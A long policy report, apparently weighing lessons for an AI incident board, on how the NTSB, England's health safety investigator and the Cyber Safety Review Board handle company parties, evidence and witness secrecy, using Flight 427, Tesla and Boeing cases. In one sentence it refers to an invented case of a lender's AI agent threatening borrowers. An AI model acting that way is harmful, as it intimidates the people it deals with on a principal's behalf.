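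The next idea came from a panel of six specialists that the NTSB set up in January 1996 to review the work of the engineers investigating the problem. The NTSB had never set up such a panel before. At its first meeting, one member recalled an early accident involving a military fighter with a similar control unit. Hot hydraulic fluid had suddenly entered the cold unit, causing its inner parts to expand and jam.

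The NTSB tested the power control unit from Flight 427 and a new one in August and October 1996. Both worked normally at what investigators then took to be ordinary flight temperatures, and also when the fluid was as hot as a failed pump might make it. Investigators then cooled each unit to about −40°F and injected fluid at 170°F. The new unit still worked, but the one from the crash stuck several times, once for about five seconds in the full left position. The crash unit's outer slide fitted more tightly than the new unit's. Engineers later took the crash unit apart at Parker and found no marks, and it passed the manufacturer's standard test again.

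A jam could therefore leave no trace, but nobody watching these tests had seen the rudder mechanism move the wrong way. Boeing's engineers studied the data independently and noticed that the valve had responded slowly and erratically. They modified a new unit to imitate a jammed outer slide and applied a full rudder command. The linkage inside the unit bent slightly, which let the inner slide travel too far and send the fluid to the wrong side. The rudder moved opposite to the command, a fault that Boeing's opponents would soon cite against it.

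In November, the NTSB measured how far off centre the outer slide had to jam before the unit stalled or reversed. In one direction, this happened at 38% of the slide's full travel in the new unit, but at only 12% in the unit from Flight 427. The figure was 17% for a unit from Eastwind Flight 517, a 737 whose crew had regained control and landed safely after a rudder problem in June 1996. Investigators had used a tool to hold the slides in place, so the tests did not show how likely a jam was.

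The evidence that a temperature difference could have jammed the valve remained weak. In February 1997, Boeing ran its own tests on a valve it had chosen for its very tight fit, and the smallest difference that jammed it was 145°F. But when Boeing measured temperatures on a test flight at the NTSB's request, the fluid entering the unit was within about 13°F of the valve housing. Even the NTSB's simulation of an overheated hydraulic system had produced a difference of only about 100°F. The NTSB acknowledged that its harshest test went beyond normal operation and used it only to show that the valve could jam without leaving a mark.

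### Two reconstructions that fitted the recorder

Boeing had a method for calculating the likely positions of the rudder and other controls from the flight recorder data. The NTSB developed its own version to check the results. It then wrote a simulation in which investigators entered control movements and adjusted them until the simulated flight matched the recorded one.

In the NTSB's best match to the flight recorder data, the first officer pressed the right pedal to correct the airplane's swing to the left, but the rudder moved left. In Boeing's version, he pressed the left pedal. The NTSB judged that both versions fit the data about equally well, so the data could not settle the dispute.

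Investigators considered how the pilots would probably have reacted. The swing to the left would have pushed them sideways in their seats, and pilots learn to correct this with the right pedal. The first officer can also be heard grunting on the cockpit recording just as the rudder moved. One speech specialist thought he was "struggling unusually hard", as if a control were resisting him. Pressing a working left pedal would have taken no more than 70 pounds of force, which should not make a pilot grunt.

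A June 1997 demonstration showed what the pilot might have been struggling with. Boeing fitted a parked 737 in Seattle with a tool that imitated the jam, and participants pushed the pedals. When the rudder reversed, the pedal rose against their feet however hard they pressed, a motion one NTSB participant called "unrelenting".

The NTSB also looked for other airline pilots who had held a full wrong rudder input until they lost control, and found none. This is only limited evidence against Boeing's theory, because the valve's ability to reverse the rudder was also unknown until late 1996. The comparison with drivers was even weaker, because a driver uses the same foot for both pedals, while a pilot uses a different foot for each, with the control column in between.

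The two other 737s gave the board more reason to suspect the rudder. Its simulations could reproduce all three events with a jammed outer slide, and the union argued that three different pilots were very unlikely to have moved the rudder at the same rate by chance. The match with United 585 is weaker evidence because investigators had to assume the wind conditions. Boeing's alternative explanation for that crash was a rotor, a rolling mass of air that forms near mountains. Boeing's model required a rotor spinning at up to 1.8 radians a second, but the strongest that scientists had documented in the area reached about 0.05.

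The board found in 1999 that the crew lost control because the rudder moved to its limit. It concluded that the rudder had "most likely deflected in a direction opposite to that commanded by the pilots", because the outer slide had jammed and the inner one had travelled too far. It did not say what caused the jam. The evidence was circumstantial, but the pilots' behaviour makes more sense if the rudder reversed than if one of them held down the wrong pedal for 22 seconds. In 2001 the board also revised its open verdict on United 585 and attributed that crash to the same rudder problem, as FlightGlobal reported.

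### What the parties contributed

The NTSB could not have done this investigation alone, and it depended most on Boeing. Boeing supplied laboratories, flight simulators, test pilots and, above all, the mathematical models of how a 737 flies. The NTSB's simulation used its own equations of motion but relied on Boeing's models of the controls, aerodynamics and engines. An error in those models could have skewed both reconstructions in the same way.

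Flight tests partly checked Boeing's models. In September 1995, pilots flew a USAir 737 from Boeing Field in Seattle and found that the rudder travelled slightly farther than the models predicted. They also found a crossover airspeed of 187 knots for an airplane in roughly the same condition as Flight 427, which had been flying at about 190. Pulling the nose up raises the crossover airspeed, so the crew's natural attempt to hold their altitude had made recovery harder. Boeing and FAA pilots flew more tests in 1997 without NTSB staff on board, though investigators had helped design the tests and reviewed the data.

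Boeing's discovery of the reversal is the best evidence in this case for letting a manufacturer take part. Its engineers recognised the significance of a small irregularity in someone else's test data, and they had the equipment to follow it up. By November the NTSB was running its own tests of the effect. In its formal submission the next year, however, Boeing argued that the fault its engineers had helped establish did not apply to Flight 427 or to anything experienced in commercial service.

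USAir and the pilots' union, ALPA, contributed less that others could not. USAir provided an airplane and could explain how its pilots trained and flew. ALPA was probably most useful as an opponent to Boeing, since it knew the 737 well enough to challenge Boeing's account and had a strong incentive to do so. An AI investigation might lack such an opponent, particularly if the deployer relied on the developer for its product and did not want to offend the developer.

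The review panel suggested testing hot fluid in a cold unit. One of its experts came from the FAA, so the panel was not completely separate from the parties. But its members had worked on other aircraft and could draw on accidents that the 737 specialists may not have known about. The board formed the panel in January 1996, 16 months into the investigation, and might have found the reversal sooner if it had done so earlier.

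### Whether advocacy slowed or changed the result

In the more than two years between the discovery of the reversal and the final report, Boeing sent the board a main submission, a supplement on human factors, a further submission and numerous letters. The board had to work to answer them, and many pages of the final report address Boeing's theories. Some of that work improved the report, because the board had to explain why its own account was better than one that fitted the flight data equally well.

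The poor flight recorder probably caused more delay. The NTSB concluded that a recorder that captured more measurements would have let investigators identify the critical rudder movements quickly. It had asked the FAA in February 1995 to require better recorders on every airline 737 by the end of that year, but the FAA called the schedule "extremely aggressive".

The delay also did passengers less harm than the dates suggest, because the board could issue recommendations before the parties had finished arguing about the cause. It recommended a redesigned power control unit in February 1997, and the FAA issued an order on it that June. Boeing was therefore redesigning the valve while arguing that it had not caused the crash, which was consistent because a company can remove a hazard without admitting that it has killed anyone.

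There is little sign that Boeing's advocacy distorted the main finding, which went against Boeing, Parker and the FAA. But the board left out the contributing cause that USAir had proposed, which was Boeing's failure to tell airlines about the crossover airspeed. The formal statement of cause describes a rudder and a valve and does not mention what Boeing knew or how the FAA had certified the design, so it does not criticise the organisations that made the decisions. The report covers certification and training at length elsewhere, so Boeing had not kept these subjects out of the investigation.

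### The RAND study and the conflict of interest

Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, asked the research organisation RAND to examine the agency's ability to investigate major accidents. RAND's Institute for Civil Justice carried out the study, which *Safety in the Skies* (RAND, 2000) describes as the most comprehensive study of the agency in its 30-year history. RAND found that recent airline accidents had stretched the NTSB's resources to the limit.

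Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), in *Safety in the Skies*, concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that might damage, or appear to damage, an investigation's integrity. They also thought that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations and form expert teams. Poor control of information and inadequate project management tools added to the problem.

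These weaknesses make the conflict of interest more serious. An agency that cannot run its own simulation has to accept the manufacturer's, and undertrained investigators may not notice what a party's engineer has left out. For Flight 427, the NTSB could check Boeing's calculations because it had written its own software, and it could call on specialists from NASA and the Air Force. Both took time and money, which a small agency has to find again for each difficult investigation.

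RAND recommended keeping the party system and strengthening it. It also recommended better training and engineering facilities, more effective management of staff and resources, and a broader statement of causes. For Flight 427, a broader statement could have included the certification of the rudder and the missing warning about airspeed. In its 2026 findings on the Washington collision, the NTSB named failures by whole organisations, which is closer to what RAND recommended.

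The NTSB still includes manufacturers and operators in its investigations. Flight 427 supports part of its 2017 reply to the victims' families, because the board did the analysis itself and rejected the position of its most important technical contributor. The submissions make it harder to accept the claim that NTSB investigations are not adversarial. Boeing and USAir were adversaries, even if not in court, and the board's analysis used models that one of them had supplied.

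In 1996, Boeing's separate work on the test data was essential. Another company might have been tempted to withhold such a result, and the NTSB might not have known what to ask for. The 2017 rule on internal reviews addresses part of this problem.

One investigation cannot show how often parties bias the board's findings. Researchers could compare party submissions with the final reports across many accidents to see whose explanations the board tends to adopt. This comparison would still miss any influence the parties had on which tests were run.

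## Tesla and Boeing: what happens when a party breaks the rules

Boeing argued hard over Flight 427, but mostly in submissions and letters that the NTSB could read and answer. In 2018, Tesla argued its case publicly during an investigation, and the NTSB removed it as a party. In 2024, Boeing discussed an open investigation with reporters, and the NTSB cut off its access to new evidence. American Airlines broke a different rule in 2010, when its technicians read a flight recorder before the NTSB had it, and the NTSB removed the airline as a party too.

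The NTSB rarely removes a party from an investigation, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by the public radio station KAXE (2018). Claims Journal's *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Crash Probe Over Autopilot Data Flap* (2018) gives the usual reasons for removal as unauthorised statements or a failure to produce information.

### Tesla and the Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which follows lane lines and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver stays ready to take over.

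Four days later, Tesla said it did not know the cause and would share no more details until the investigation was over. Within three days, it released more details anyway. According to the timeline in *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018), Tesla announced on March 30 that Autopilot had been on. It added that the car had warned Huang earlier in the drive to hold the wheel, and had not detected his hands on it in the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB later confirmed the six-second detail, but a hurried reader could easily have thought the warnings came just before the crash.

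Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on April 6. He explained the party system and warned Musk that the NTSB typically removes parties that break its rules. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay.

Around April 10, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued another statement without telling the NTSB. The company argued that the crash could only have happened if Huang "was not paying attention to the road". It also said, citing the family, that Huang had known Autopilot was unreliable where he crashed. Investigators later confirmed that the car had steered towards the same place on earlier trips, according to ABC7 News. Tesla used that history as evidence that Huang had knowingly taken a risk, though his family could also use it as evidence of a fault in the car.

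The public docket includes Sumwalt's letter removing Tesla as a party to the investigation (NTSB, 2018). In the letter, he objected that Tesla's public statement was incomplete and that it speculated about the cause. The probable cause in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* supports his objection. Tesla was right that Huang was distracted, but it left out Autopilot's limitations, which the board also named in the probable cause, and its own ineffective monitoring of drivers, which the board listed as a contributing factor.

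Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice on Tuesday, April 10. In a call the next day, Sumwalt told Musk that the NTSB was removing the company. Sumwalt and Dennis Jones, the NTSB's managing director, were both on the call and described it to Siddiqui in *Musk’s Fury Over a Tesla Investigation Foreshadowed His War on Washington*. They remembered Musk arguing, threatening to sue and finally saying that he did not want Tesla removed. He would have had little reason to say so if Tesla had withdrawn the day before. This is one side's recollection, but Sumwalt's letter, written the day after the call, also says that he told Musk of the removal then. Bloomberg's *Musk Hung Up on NTSB Chief in Testy April Call* (2018) reports that Tesla announced its version first.

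The NTSB still needed the car's data, and Siddiqui writes that its investigators could not retrieve or decode it without Tesla's help. Tesla had read at least some of it by March 30, almost two weeks before the NTSB removed the company from the investigation. Tesla promised continued technical assistance as it left (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*), and the NTSB expected it to keep answering requests for data (ISHN, 2018, *Tesla kicked out of NTSB investigation*).

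The investigators did get the data they needed. The NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) already relies on performance data downloaded from the vehicle. Some of the data was on a memory card inside the car, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. The NTSB's case summary does not mention a subpoena, so Tesla may have cooperated without one. It had some reason to cooperate because it was still a party to two other NTSB investigations, into a crash near Los Angeles and a battery fire.

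### Boeing's briefing on the door plug

On June 25, 2024, nearly six months after a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, Boeing held a long-planned media briefing about quality improvements in its factories. Elizabeth Lund, its senior vice president for quality, talked about the accident. The NTSB had not known about the briefing. When it asked for details afterwards, Boeing sent a transcript.

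Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, complaining that Lund had released unpublished information and speculated about possible causes. The NTSB had also verified that some of what she told reporters was either inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. If any of the unknown information was true, Boeing had also failed in its duty to share information promptly.

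The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual who had worked on the door plug. Focusing on one worker leaves out the company that trained and supervised them. Boeing may not have meant it that way. Swezey, in *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*, quoted a Boeing statement saying that the company deeply regretted some of the comments and had intended them "to make clear our responsibility in the accident". The ban on public analysis applies whether a company accepts or denies blame.

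This was Boeing's second warning of the year, after a letter on March 13. The NTSB also brought up a remark that Boeing's chief engineer, Howard McKenzie, had made a week before the briefing. A Southwest Airlines 737 Max had recently gone into a Dutch roll, a motion in which an airplane's tail swings from side to side as its wings rock. McKenzie said this had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing", but NTSB investigators had not yet ruled out either cause.

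The NTSB considered removing Boeing altogether but chose a partial penalty. Boeing lost access to the information the NTSB produced while building the factual record. It also lost its party status at the investigative hearing on August 6 and 7, where the NTSB barred it from questioning the other participants. The NTSB said it would subpoena company witnesses, including Lund if necessary.

Boeing remained a party to the investigation and still had to protect investigative information and follow the NTSB's directions. It presumably also kept the right to file a submission, though it would have had less evidence to work with while the restrictions lasted.

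The NTSB also reported the briefing to the Justice Department, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). The department was already investigating Boeing in connection with a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a criminal case while a company meets certain conditions. The agreement arose from Boeing's dealings with the FAA before the fatal 737 MAX crashes. The referral gave the sanction more force than the NTSB could have supplied alone, but that force depended on Boeing's existing legal trouble. The referral concerned what Boeing had told reporters, not what its employees had told investigators, though that distinction might not reassure an anxious engineer.

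The NTSB still faulted Boeing's management after sanctioning the company. In its 2025 probable cause finding, the board blamed the way Boeing trained and supervised its factory staff, not the individual Boeing had said the NTSB was looking for. This is not good evidence that the board was punishing Boeing. The bolts were already missing when the plane was delivered, so a finding about how Boeing ran its factory was likely whatever Lund had said in June.

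### American Airlines and the flight recorder

On December 29, 2010, an American Airlines Boeing 757 ran off the end of a snowy runway at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Nobody was hurt. After minor incidents like this, the NTSB often asks the airline to carry the recorders to Washington on its own aircraft, because that is usually fastest. The airline must bring them without delay and must not read them.

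American flew the recorders to Tulsa, Oklahoma, where its technicians downloaded the data from the flight data recorder but left the cockpit voice recorder alone. Both recorders reached the NTSB's laboratory on the evening of December 30. FlightSource's *American Airlines Breaches Accident Protocol* (2010) dates the announcement of American's removal to December 31.

The NTSB examined the flight data recorder and found nothing missing or altered. FlightGlobal reported that American said the download was "part of its normal safety investigation" and that it had not tried to get around the NTSB. Deborah Hersman, then the board's chairman, replied that strict procedures were vital to the integrity of investigations.

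Hersman had a good reason to act even though the data was intact. An airline that reads a recorder first can prepare its explanation, or its pilots, before investigators question anyone. There is no evidence that American used the data this way. But if the NTSB punished only airlines that altered the data, any airline could read a recorder first without penalty as long as it changed nothing.

The NTSB could hardly apply the same rule to an AI developer. The transcripts are usually on the company's own computers, and its staff may have to read them to discover that anything went wrong. Investigators would need another way to make sure the records they received were complete.

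The removal had mild consequences for American Airlines. The NTSB still promised the airline "any and all" information it needed to correct safety problems, according to AIN's *NTSB Strips American Airlines of Party Status in Overrun Investigation* (2011). After the airline began an internal review, the NTSB took no further action.

Investigators also kept using evidence from the airline. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun, American Airlines Flight 2253* (2012) draws on American's manuals and training records and on interviews with its pilots. Sumwalt, then a board member, noted in that report that a fault in the speedbrakes, wing panels that help an airplane stop, was hard to identify until the same airplane malfunctioned again three months later. The NTSB had excluded American by then, but it still needed to know what happened to the airplane.

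Although the board had excluded American from the investigation, it blamed a manufacturing defect in the speedbrake mechanism as well as the captain's failure to check the speedbrakes and extend them by hand.

### The companies' case against silence

Tesla argued that the NTSB's rules made the public less safe. It said it had spoken out to correct "misleading claims" about Autopilot. It expected the investigation to last 12 to 24 months, and during that time drivers who believed the claims might stop using a system that Tesla thought would protect them. Musk told Sumwalt that more people would die as a result. Tesla also accused the NTSB of releasing incomplete information while preventing the company "from telling all the facts".

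Tesla's evidence was weak. The company compared one death per 320 million miles in Teslas with Autopilot hardware to one per 86 million miles across all American vehicles. But the first figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off. Siddiqui adds that Autopilot was designed for highways, where driving is simpler. Even a reliable average would not have explained why one particular car hit a barrier.

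A better argument for letting companies speak is that the party rules do not bind victims' families, their lawyers or outside commentators. Huang's relatives were free to tell a television station about the car's earlier swerves. But a company that remains a party cannot answer such claims in any detail for a year or more. If a claim is false, the company may lose customers over it long before the board publishes its report.

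The rules provide some relief. Tesla said it wanted, among other things, to remind drivers to stay alert, and it could have asked for permission to do that. It could also have asked the NTSB to publish a particular fact early, though the NTSB would have decided whether and when to publish it. In its letter to Boeing, the NTSB accepted that it had to correct the record when a party released incorrect information. Part 831 does not require it to do the same when somebody else makes a false claim about a party.

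An exception for replies would be hard to control, because most companies that blame someone else believe they are correcting the record. In 2014, UPS and its pilots' union each commented publicly on the crash of a UPS cargo plane at Birmingham, Alabama. The NTSB removed both from the investigation, which ISHN's *Pilots association is kicked out of NTSB’s plane crash investigation* (2014) reported under the line "It doesn't matter who started it". Removal was harsh on whichever side was replying, but without it the two could have kept answering each other until the investigation ended. The restriction would be easier to defend if the NTSB also had to quickly correct serious falsehoods about parties.

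### How much exclusion hurts

An excluded company no longer sees information and findings before they become official, as Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model X* explained when Tesla was removed. It also loses its seats in the specialist groups and its right to propose findings. These losses are serious for a company that does not yet know what went wrong or needs to see evidence that others hold.

They mattered less to Tesla, which understood the car's data better than the NTSB did and had already decided that the driver was at fault. Tesla also had a valuable product to defend, and leaving the investigation gave it more freedom to influence public opinion. The NTSB's punishment for talking released Tesla from its promise not to talk publicly. The partial penalty for Boeing avoided this problem, since Boeing lost access to the information but still had to keep quiet.

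Tesla also had little to fear from the NTSB's other powers. The company pointed out in its statement that the NTSB was only an advisory body, and that it had a "strong and positive relationship" with its actual regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The NTSB also has far less money than many of the companies it investigates. Jones used to joke that some of the manufacturers could pay for the agency's whole budget with a single airliner.

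Even so, Musk apparently wanted to stay, and Tesla hurried to announce its withdrawal before the NTSB could announce the company's removal. Exclusion is embarrassing, perhaps more so for a company like Boeing that depends on the government's confidence. *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that the June briefing further strained Boeing's relations with government agencies.

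The threat of exclusion does not always deter companies from breaking the rules. Tesla broke them about four days after an explicit warning, and Boeing did so less than four months after one. But companies that stay silent because they fear exclusion do not make the news, so the known cases probably make the threat look weaker than it is.

Removing a party can also hurt the investigation. Siddiqui describes removing Tesla as a considerable risk for the NTSB, which relied on the company's expertise to decode the data. An AI board would run a greater risk if it expelled the only company able to run the model and explain its records. The developer would know this and might expect the board to overlook a few press statements that broke the rules.

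The NTSB's subpoena power makes its threat to penalize parties more credible. The agency rarely uses this power, according to Claims Journal, but a company knows that it cannot withhold its evidence by leaving an investigation. The NTSB announced on the same day that Boeing would lose access and that it would face subpoenas, so Boeing still had to supply evidence but received much less information in return. A board without subpoena power would have to choose between tolerating a breach and losing the company's records.

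## England's health safety investigator: protecting what witnesses say

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates incidents in English healthcare that put patients at risk. Like the NTSB, it can compel people to hand over evidence, but it has no party system. It depends much more on what doctors, nurses and managers tell its investigators, and the law keeps most of that testimony from employers, courts and professional regulators. This protection is called the safe space.

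The government set up HSSIB's predecessor, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), in April 2016 to examine up to 30 serious incidents a year, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gov response to the Report of the JC HSSI Bill*. HSIB began work in 2017 inside the National Health Service (NHS), the organisation it was investigating, according to HSSIB's *HSIB legacy*. The NTSB had started in a similar position inside the Department of Transportation. In its *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment*, the health department argued that only legislation could guarantee the investigators' independence, powers and safe space. HSSIB replaced HSIB on October 1, 2023.

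### Why healthcare was a hard field for the aviation model

Medical accidents often leave much less evidence than air crashes, where investigators have wreckage and recordings and can quickly list the companies involved. By the time anyone investigates, the staff have changed shifts and the equipment is back in use. The notes may show that a nurse gave the wrong dose but not that she was covering two wards and thought a colleague had checked it.

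The evidence is also spread across several organisations. A patient whose cancer was diagnosed too late may have seen a family doctor, a scanning clinic and two hospitals, and each will have its own records and view of who should have acted. No single organisation can explain the whole case the way Boeing could explain a 737.

A nurse questioned about a safety incident has good reason to keep quiet, because she could face discipline from her employer, a negligence claim, a criminal inquiry and action by a professional council that can end her career. A party system could make this worse, since a hospital representative helping to gather the facts would work for her employer.

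AI incidents can present both problems. In the invented case of the lender whose agent threatened borrowers, two companies hold the evidence, and the lender's employees may be as nervous as the nurse.

### Powers to enter, demand and question

Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, an HSSIB investigator can enter any premises in England except a private home, copy documents, inspect equipment, and take it away if this would not endanger a patient. The investigator can also send anyone a written notice requiring them to attend an interview, or to supply information or documents by a set date. The notice must give the grounds for believing the person can provide something the investigation needs.

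It is an offence to ignore a notice without a reasonable excuse, to intentionally obstruct a search, or to give HSSIB information that one knows or suspects is materially false or misleading. Each offence is punishable by a fine, and company directors can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or allowed it through neglect.

A witness may still refuse to provide anything that might incriminate them. The nurse could stay silent about the mistake investigators most want to understand, but the safe space gives her a reason to talk about it. It also makes compulsion fairer to people who must answer. MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* presents the protection and the power to compel as parts of one arrangement.

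HSSIB chooses its own cases using criteria it must publish, but the health secretary can order an investigation and set a date for the final report. If HSSIB seriously fails in its duties, the health secretary can tell it how to carry them out, but not what to conclude in an investigation.

### What the safe space covers

The Act bans HSSIB and its current and former staff from disclosing "protected material", which is anything HSSIB holds for its investigations that relates to a patient safety incident and is not already lawfully public. Examples include an interview recording and HSSIB's copy of a staff rota. A person who knowingly or recklessly breaks the ban commits an offence if they know or suspect that the disclosure is prohibited. Other authorities generally cannot use their own powers to take the material from HSSIB.

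The ban doesn't make the hospital's original rota secret. A patient or regulator with a right to see it can still ask the hospital for it, and the hospital cannot hide a document by giving HSSIB a copy.

Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* contains the main exceptions. HSSIB's chief investigator can show protected material to an outsider when an investigation requires it, for example to an engineer who understands a particular infusion pump. An engineer who then knowingly passes the material on without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. An AI board could use a similar rule to consult a developer's staff about selected transcripts without making the developer a party to the investigation. The board would get less help this way, because an engineer who sees only a selection cannot point out what is missing.

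HSSIB can also disclose material to someone able to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but only as much as that person needs. If a surgeon admitted to continuing a dangerous practice, HSSIB could disclose this before finishing its report. A separate exception for criminal cases covers only offences against the investigation itself, such as lying to HSSIB, so police investigating a patient's death would normally need a court order.

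Anyone can apply to the High Court for such an order, so witnesses can't count on absolute secrecy. The court has to decide whether the interests of justice outweigh the harm disclosure might do by deterring people from talking to investigators, now or in future, and by holding back safety improvements. HSSIB can argue its side.

The health secretary can create further exceptions by regulation, but cannot define an exception by the incident the material concerns. Without that limit, a minister under pressure could allow disclosure of the material from one notorious death, and every later witness would know that their own evidence might be disclosed in the same way.

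HSSIB's reports are also protected. US law bars NTSB reports from damages suits, while HSSIB's are inadmissible in those suits and also in criminal trials, employment tribunals and hearings before professional regulators. The High Court can admit a published report, but not a draft, after weighing the same interests.

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governs accident investigations involving more than one country, has a similar test for disclosure. Before witness statements, cockpit recordings or similar records are released, a designated authority has to weigh the benefit of release against the likely harm to investigations. The NTSB declined to adopt this test for witness statements. Annex 13 also makes prevention the sole objective of investigations and excludes blame and liability. It differs from the English law in how it brings in companies. The countries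 that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or airline. MHI RJ Aviation joined the Washington investigation this way, as an adviser to the Canadians. An AI board could use the same arrangement for a foreign developer if the developer's country had an investigator to send.

### Comments on drafts and replies to recommendations

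Before publishing a report, HSSIB must send a draft to anyone it reasonably believes the report could adversely affect, such as a hospital, an equipment maker or a member of staff. If someone entitled to a draft has died, it goes to whoever appears best placed to represent their interests. HSSIB may also send the draft to other people, but an injured patient has no automatic right to it unless the report might adversely affect them. HSSIB must, however, publish a process for involving patients and families in its investigations.

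Recipients can comment by a deadline, and if HSSIB does not take a comment into account, it must explain why to the recipient. This is nearly the reverse of the NTSB's approach, because an English hospital can comment on the analysis without having joined the investigation. The hospital can correct a factual error before the error does damage, but it can also privately press for gentler wording. The public can't compare the hospital's request with the final text, as it can with the party submissions in an NTSB docket.

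Anyone who receives a recommendation must reply in writing, stating what they propose to do, and HSSIB can publish the reply. But the Act does not oblige them to follow the recommendation, and it sets no penalty for a late or evasive reply.

HSIB's 2019 investigation, *Undetected button/coin cell battery ingestion in children*, examined the death of a three-year-old girl who had swallowed a coin-sized battery without anyone knowing. Investigators asked why the injury is so hard to recognise when nobody has seen the child swallow anything, and did not try to decide which clinician should have noticed it. They also looked at the safety of the batteries themselves, so some of the work fell to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the national product regulator, which no hospital's internal review could have directed.

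In 2021 the British Standards Institution published a specification for safer button batteries, PAS 7055, which that office had sponsored. The specification is voluntary, which makes it a weaker result than a legal requirement. HSIB did this work before it had statutory powers or a statutory safe space. The case supports looking for causes across a whole system, but it doesn't show how much those legal protections add.

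### What families cannot see

The safe space can keep families from learning what staff said about their own relative's care. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, in *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, described a client who had used data protection law to ask for HSIB's documents. The firm believed she had an arguable case until the 2022 Act cast what it called "a cloak of secrecy" over the investigators' work. (The ban on disclosure did not take effect until October 2023.)

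HSSIB replies that its reports include all the relevant safety information it obtains. Its investigators also check that healthcare organisations have met their duty of candour, a legal duty to be open with patients they have harmed. The family should therefore hear what happened from the hospital, and learn from HSSIB how problems in the healthcare system made it possible.

This division of work is reasonable if the hospital is honest. If it isn't, HSSIB may hold the testimony that would expose the hospital, and the family would have to persuade the High Court to release that testimony. HSSIB also decides which information is relevant, and outsiders have no docket they can use to check its decisions.

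HSSIB's reports do not name individuals or organisations. The Act requires consent only for naming individuals, so HSSIB chooses to leave out the names of hospitals. This would be a poor choice for an AI board, because other deployers would need to know which model had failed, and readers could often guess the developer anyway, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

A safe space does not suit every inquiry. According to Boyes Turner's *HSSIB takes over patient safety investigations*, the safe space made HSSIB unsuitable for investigating maternity cases such as stillbirths and severe brain injuries in babies, so these went to a separate programme. HSJ's *Government drops proposal for secret trust investigations* reports that the government also dropped a proposal to create safe spaces for hospital trusts' internal investigations. Under that proposal, the organisation under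 suspicion would have controlled both the inquiry and what was kept secret. The same problem would arise if a developer reviewed its own model.

There is limited evidence that the safe space makes people more candid. An HSSIB witness told MPs in June 2026 that organisations across the country now ask its investigators to visit, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. This account is encouraging, but it comes from HSSIB itself, and the organisations may be responding as much to its practice of not naming them as to the legal protection.

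### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) nearly ended HSSIB's existence as a separate body. The review, led by Penny Dash, examined six organisations and recommended moving HSSIB's functions to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects English health and care providers. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, the investigators would have worked there as a discrete branch. The government accepted the recommendation and put it in the Health Bill of 2026.

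Ministers thought healthcare providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator. In the Department of Health and Social Care's May fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), they promised to keep the safe space and to stop CQC staff outside the investigation branch from seeing protected material. They also said the transfer would wait until the CQC's performance had improved.

The government had identified a real problem. In a newsletter, James Titcombe, chief executive of the charity Patient Safety Watch, cited the Dash review's count of 1,400 recommendations in 30 reports over 30 years and complained that too many had been ignored. But Titcombe did not think a merger was the answer. Most of those 30 years came before HSSIB existed, so the figure does not measure HSSIB's own record.

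Opponents worried that witnesses would not trust the CQC to keep their statements protected. In a Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, an MP pointed out that the CQC has a legal duty to act on information it receives. Whatever the law said, a nurse might reasonably doubt that an admission made to one part of the CQC would be kept from the other. That doubt could damage an investigation even if nobody leaked anything.

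In July 2025, Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, asked what would happen if an investigation found the regulator itself at fault, as the NTSB found the FAA after the Alaska Airlines blowout. Titcombe's newsletter later reported that the CQC had warned of serious conflicts of interest. When MPs debated the transfer in July 2026, they considered an amendment that would have created an oversight committee with most of its members from outside the CQC, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*.

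The government abandoned the plan in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported. On October 22 the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to say it was preserving HSSIB's current legal status. The bill has yet to become law, and UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) lists amendments for the Lords committee stage as late as November 24. The 2022 Act still requires the health secretary to review how effectively HSSIB investigates and to report to Parliament by the end of September 2027.

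## The Cyber Safety Review Board: industry experts without legal powers

The United States tried something like an NTSB for digital failures from 2022 to January 2025, when the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) reviewed major cyber incidents and published its findings. Some of its members worked for technology companies and helped write its conclusions, which the NTSB does not allow industry employees to do. Unlike the NTSB and HSSIB, the CSRB had no power to compel evidence.

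### Thirty years of proposals

*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) traces the idea to 1991, when the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called for a central record of computer break-ins. Security specialists repeated the proposal for decades in blog posts, journals and testimony to Congress. In 2016 two of them, Adam Shostack and Steven Bellovin, remarked that people kept asking for such a body and nobody acted, and they suggested investigating why.

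Interest revived in December 2020, after the discovery that hackers had got into US government agencies through software from SolarWinds. The following spring, Harvard's Belfer Center held an online workshop for more than 70 experts, including leaders from the NTSB. Knake and colleagues wrote it up, though they did not present their findings as a consensus.

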